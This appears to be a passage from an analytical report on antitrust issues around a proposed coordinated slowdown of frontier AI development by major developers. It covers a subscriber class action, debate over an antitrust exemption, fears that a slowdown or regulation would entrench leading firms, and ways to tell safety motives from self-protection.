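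According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the subscribers say the coordination began with the July letter but mostly took place on 12 September. They accept that AI development may need to slow down for safety, and their lead lawyer says AI could kill everyone if private agreements govern its safety. They object to the companies settling the matter among themselves, but Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

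The subscribers will probably find it hardest to prove that an agreement exists. Four executives praising the same essay on the same day is suspicious, but American law allows rivals to hold the same opinion, and even to behave alike, if each decides for itself. The July letter is also weak evidence, because individual employees signed it, it asked only for tools, and the law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government. Messages in which the companies discussed release dates or the size of training runs would be much stronger evidence.

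Proving harm may also be difficult. The companies kept releasing models in the weeks around Amodei's essay, so subscribers would need to show that better ones would have arrived sooner without an agreement. A court has dismissed the antitrust claim in the ChatGPT subscribers' separate case against Microsoft, Dreid reported, though that case was about a supplier rather than a pact among rivals.

If the subscribers prove an agreement to slow down, the companies' good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered the case of an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so competitors couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competition was dangerous. Developers who defended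 an agreement by saying that racing forces them to neglect safety would be making a similar argument.

The court has so far dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI asked to separate its part of the case and to send the dispute to private arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the claims.

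That same month, four nonprofit groups sued most of the same companies for the opposite reason. They want a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models because they say the companies endanger the public. The groups cite reported cyberattacks involving AI, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If a court ordered a halt, the companies could obey it without making an agreement with each other.

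### Whether the companies need an exemption

Most of the officials who have spoken publicly oppose an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, suggested that existing law was adequate and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the same job under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

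OpenAI's Chris Lehane also saw no need for a waiver for safety talks, and said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. But by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

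The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. If one developer warns another about a way to bypass models' safeguards, antitrust law probably allows it. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, as long as they didn't share information about prices, output or business plans. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise finds more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

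Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that an agreement to delay training or release is much riskier because it looks like an agreement to restrict output. The 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate on pace. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects some protection, including from triple damages if the companies notify the government, but it is meant for companies that do research together and is a poor fit for an agreement to do less research. Officials who say that no exemption is necessary are probably right about sharing safety information, but a joint slowdown, which has the greatest potential for abuse, might need one.

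The government has not settled the matter. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies during work on the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). After Amodei's essay, lawmakers and smaller firms questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it whether it would challenge a specific plan. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

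### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Smaller developers have reason to fear a slowdown. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models argues that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. The institute, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst of the Canadian developer Cohere says a freeze would lock in the advantage of companies that already have the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warns that smaller firms could end up selling themselves to an incumbent or closing.

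Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies begging for regulation seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Chinese state media suspected that the plan was aimed at China. *China Daily* compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and other state outlets called it a response to Chinese competition. Amodei's essay partly supports this suspicion, because he wrote openly that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. That would protect American developers as a group, though his stated reason is fear of what an authoritarian government could do with the technology.

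Bellamy's objection is strong against a freeze that applies to everybody, but much weaker against one that applies only to the leaders. Suppose his institute is six months behind and continues at full speed while the leaders drop to half speed. In a year the institute makes 12 months of progress and the leaders make six, so it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy works roughly like this, with the follower racing until it draws level with the leader. In practice, a follower may gain less, because some of its progress comes from copying the leaders, who would be giving it less to copy.

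Amodei's defenders can also point out that leaders lose revenue when they slow down. This is a good reply when one company pauses alone, as Anthropic did in November, because its customers can leave. It is a weaker reply for a joint slowdown, because the companies would lose any new business that better models would have brought in, but they wouldn't lose customers to each other and would save money on training. Whether leaders would gain financially therefore depends mostly on how fast the market would have grown.

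A slowdown could also keep profits up by letting developers sell each model for longer. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and earns $300 million a month after paying for the chips that run it. If competition forces the developer to replace it after six months, the developer loses $200 million. If all the rivals agree to wait a year, it makes $1.6 billion. Even a company that sincerely fears the technology would therefore also have a financial reason to favor a slowdown, especially just before it sells shares to the public.

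### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can also restrain its competitors by supporting a rule that hurts them more than it hurts the company, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose safety tests and reports cost $20 million a year regardless of a developer's size. A developer with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, and one with $100 million would spend 20%. If the rule drove the smaller developer out of business and moved $50 million of its profit to the larger one, the larger one would gain $30 million after paying its own compliance costs.

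Rules can help incumbents even if no incumbent asked for them. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. Websites soon used about 15% fewer suppliers, and the suppliers' market became about 17% more concentrated, with Google among the winners. So an incumbent that benefits from a regulation hasn't necessarily captured the regulator.

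AI developers have both supported and opposed regulation. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models but spare small companies and open-source developers. The following month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for models costing more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed the bill.

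SB 1047 left out most small firms, so it offered the leading companies little protection from them. Even leaders that wanted to use regulation against small competitors therefore had reason to oppose the bill. These cases suggest that most developers disliked rules that were expensive for themselves, whatever they said in public about wanting regulation.

AI developers' clearest requests to restrict competitors have been about China. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to work towards keeping Chinese-made models out of allied countries and to override state AI laws. Anthropic has supported strict controls on exporting advanced chips to China. In July 2026 it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but said it had never sought a ban on open-weight models, as Willison notes. These policies may protect national security, but they also hold back some of the developers' cheapest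 competitors.

Anthropic's wider proposals attracted the same suspicion. In June 2026 Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory testing of frontier models and for government power to block dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of locking in its own dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* soon compared the plan to drug companies designing an approval process that no maker of generic drugs could afford. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks called the plan "a DMV for AI", referring to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for long queues, and said that waiting for approval would handicap the United States against China.

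According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer of very large models only if it had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That would leave out most start-ups. If Congress dropped the revenue and spending tests, a rule based only on the computing power used in training, like the one Sacks says Anthropic wants, could cover much smaller firms.

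The draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress in the autumn would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and reporting. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the federal standard was too weak to justify overriding the states. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise that part, and that its ideas on pacing were too new to be in the bill. The best-supported complaint about the draft is that it could limit Anthropic's own obligations. The draft offers less support for the charge that the company wants to burden start-ups with paperwork.

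### Telling caution from self-protection

How the companies use the money and chips they save would be strong evidence of their motives. A developer that agrees to train less may profit if it uses the spare chips to serve more paying customers, but it forgoes that profit if it moves them to safety research or leaves them idle. A public commitment on computing power, checked by outsiders, would therefore be stronger evidence than a promise to release models less often. OpenAI's failure to deliver the computing power it pledged to its superalignment team is a reason to insist on outside checks.

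It also matters whether followers can keep improving their models. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. A limit on how capable any model may be, raised as safety improves, would let followers catch up with the leaders, whereas a limit on how fast each company may improve would preserve the current ranking. Leaders who support a limit on capability are putting their lead at risk, so their support is better evidence of caution than support for a limit on speed.

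Outside verification is harder to interpret, because a cartel also needs to know whether its members are cheating. The German car makers' technical meetings gave each company information about the others' plans. Evaluators could do the same for AI developers if they passed details of each one's progress to its competitors. They would help safety much more, and a cartel much less, if they reported dangers to the public or the government and kept ordinary business plans from rivals. Anthropic's and OpenAI's attempts to limit what evaluators may publish are therefore discouraging, although a few of those limits would protect real trade secrets.

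Developers worried mainly about danger would also share safety methods with companies outside the agreement, since a disaster at a small developer could hurt everyone. Sharing only among themselves is weak evidence of that concern, because the American car makers shared their patents too, and the Justice Department saw this as part of how they avoided competing. The 1969 settlement made them license the patents to anyone for free. Frontier developers could publish the filters and tests they already use, leaving out details that would help attackers, and they wouldn't need a court order or an antitrust waiver to do it.
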